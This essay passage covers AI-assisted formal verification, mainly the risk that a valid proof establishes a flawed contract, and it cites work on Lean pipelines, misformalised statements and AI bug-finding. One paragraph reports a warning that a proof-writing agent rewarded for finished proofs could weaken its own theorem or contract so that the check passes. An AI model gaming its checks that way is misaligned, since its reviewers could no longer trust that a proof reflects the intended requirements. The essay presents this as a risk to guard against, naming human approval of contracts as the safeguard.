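Proving that code computes the right answer requires a fuller contract. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that does this for deployed cryptographic code. Tools translate the code into Lean, and libraries of formal cryptography supply the definitions of correct behaviour. AI systems then write proofs that the translated code meets those definitions. An auditor can concentrate on the translation tools and the definitions, which many projects can share.

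### A valid proof of the wrong contract

Designs are much easier to check when proofs take little effort to produce, but a valid proof can still show only that a module meets a bad contract. Suppose the contract for a sorting module is "return a list in ascending order". A module that always returns an empty list meets this contract, and an AI system could prove that in seconds. The contract should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

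AI systems that write the contract as well as the proof often get the contract wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a system that had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and anything follows from it, including 51. They also cite a study in which 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal statements were valid Lean, but only 60.5 percent faithfully expressed the original mathematics.

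They warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug. If the agent is allowed to edit its own contract, loosening it is the easiest way to finish the proof. A project can remove this incentive by having people approve the contract before the agent starts and rejecting any later change they haven't reviewed.

The contract also has to describe the program that runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a verified version of the compression library zlib. The search found no memory errors in the application code in 105 million runs, but it did find two bugs outside the part the proofs covered, including a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs.

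Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a system for proving which language model produced a reply. The system consists of a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code, but its developers don't promise that the three agree. To check, someone has to read the Lean statements by hand.

AI can help check contracts too. If the auditor writes down the hazards, a language model can try to prove that the contract excludes them. It can also look for surprising behaviour that the contract allows, such as returning an empty list, and show it to the reviewer. Client proofs can also reveal gaps in a contract. A developer who tries to prove that a program finds the median, using only the contract "return a list in ascending order", will fail and discover the missing requirement.

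All these checks depend on somebody knowing what to ask for. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. Some requirements may be implicit in the code, where an AI system could find them, but an experiment at Anthropic suggests that finding them is still difficult.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports how well Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 21 known bugs in which software broke one of its own rules:

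| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when researchers also supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |

For each bug, the researchers supplied the rule it was known to break. That also hinted at where to look, so the table overstates the value of an ordinary contract. Newer models need less help. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by reviewing only the code, though it may have seen some of them in training.
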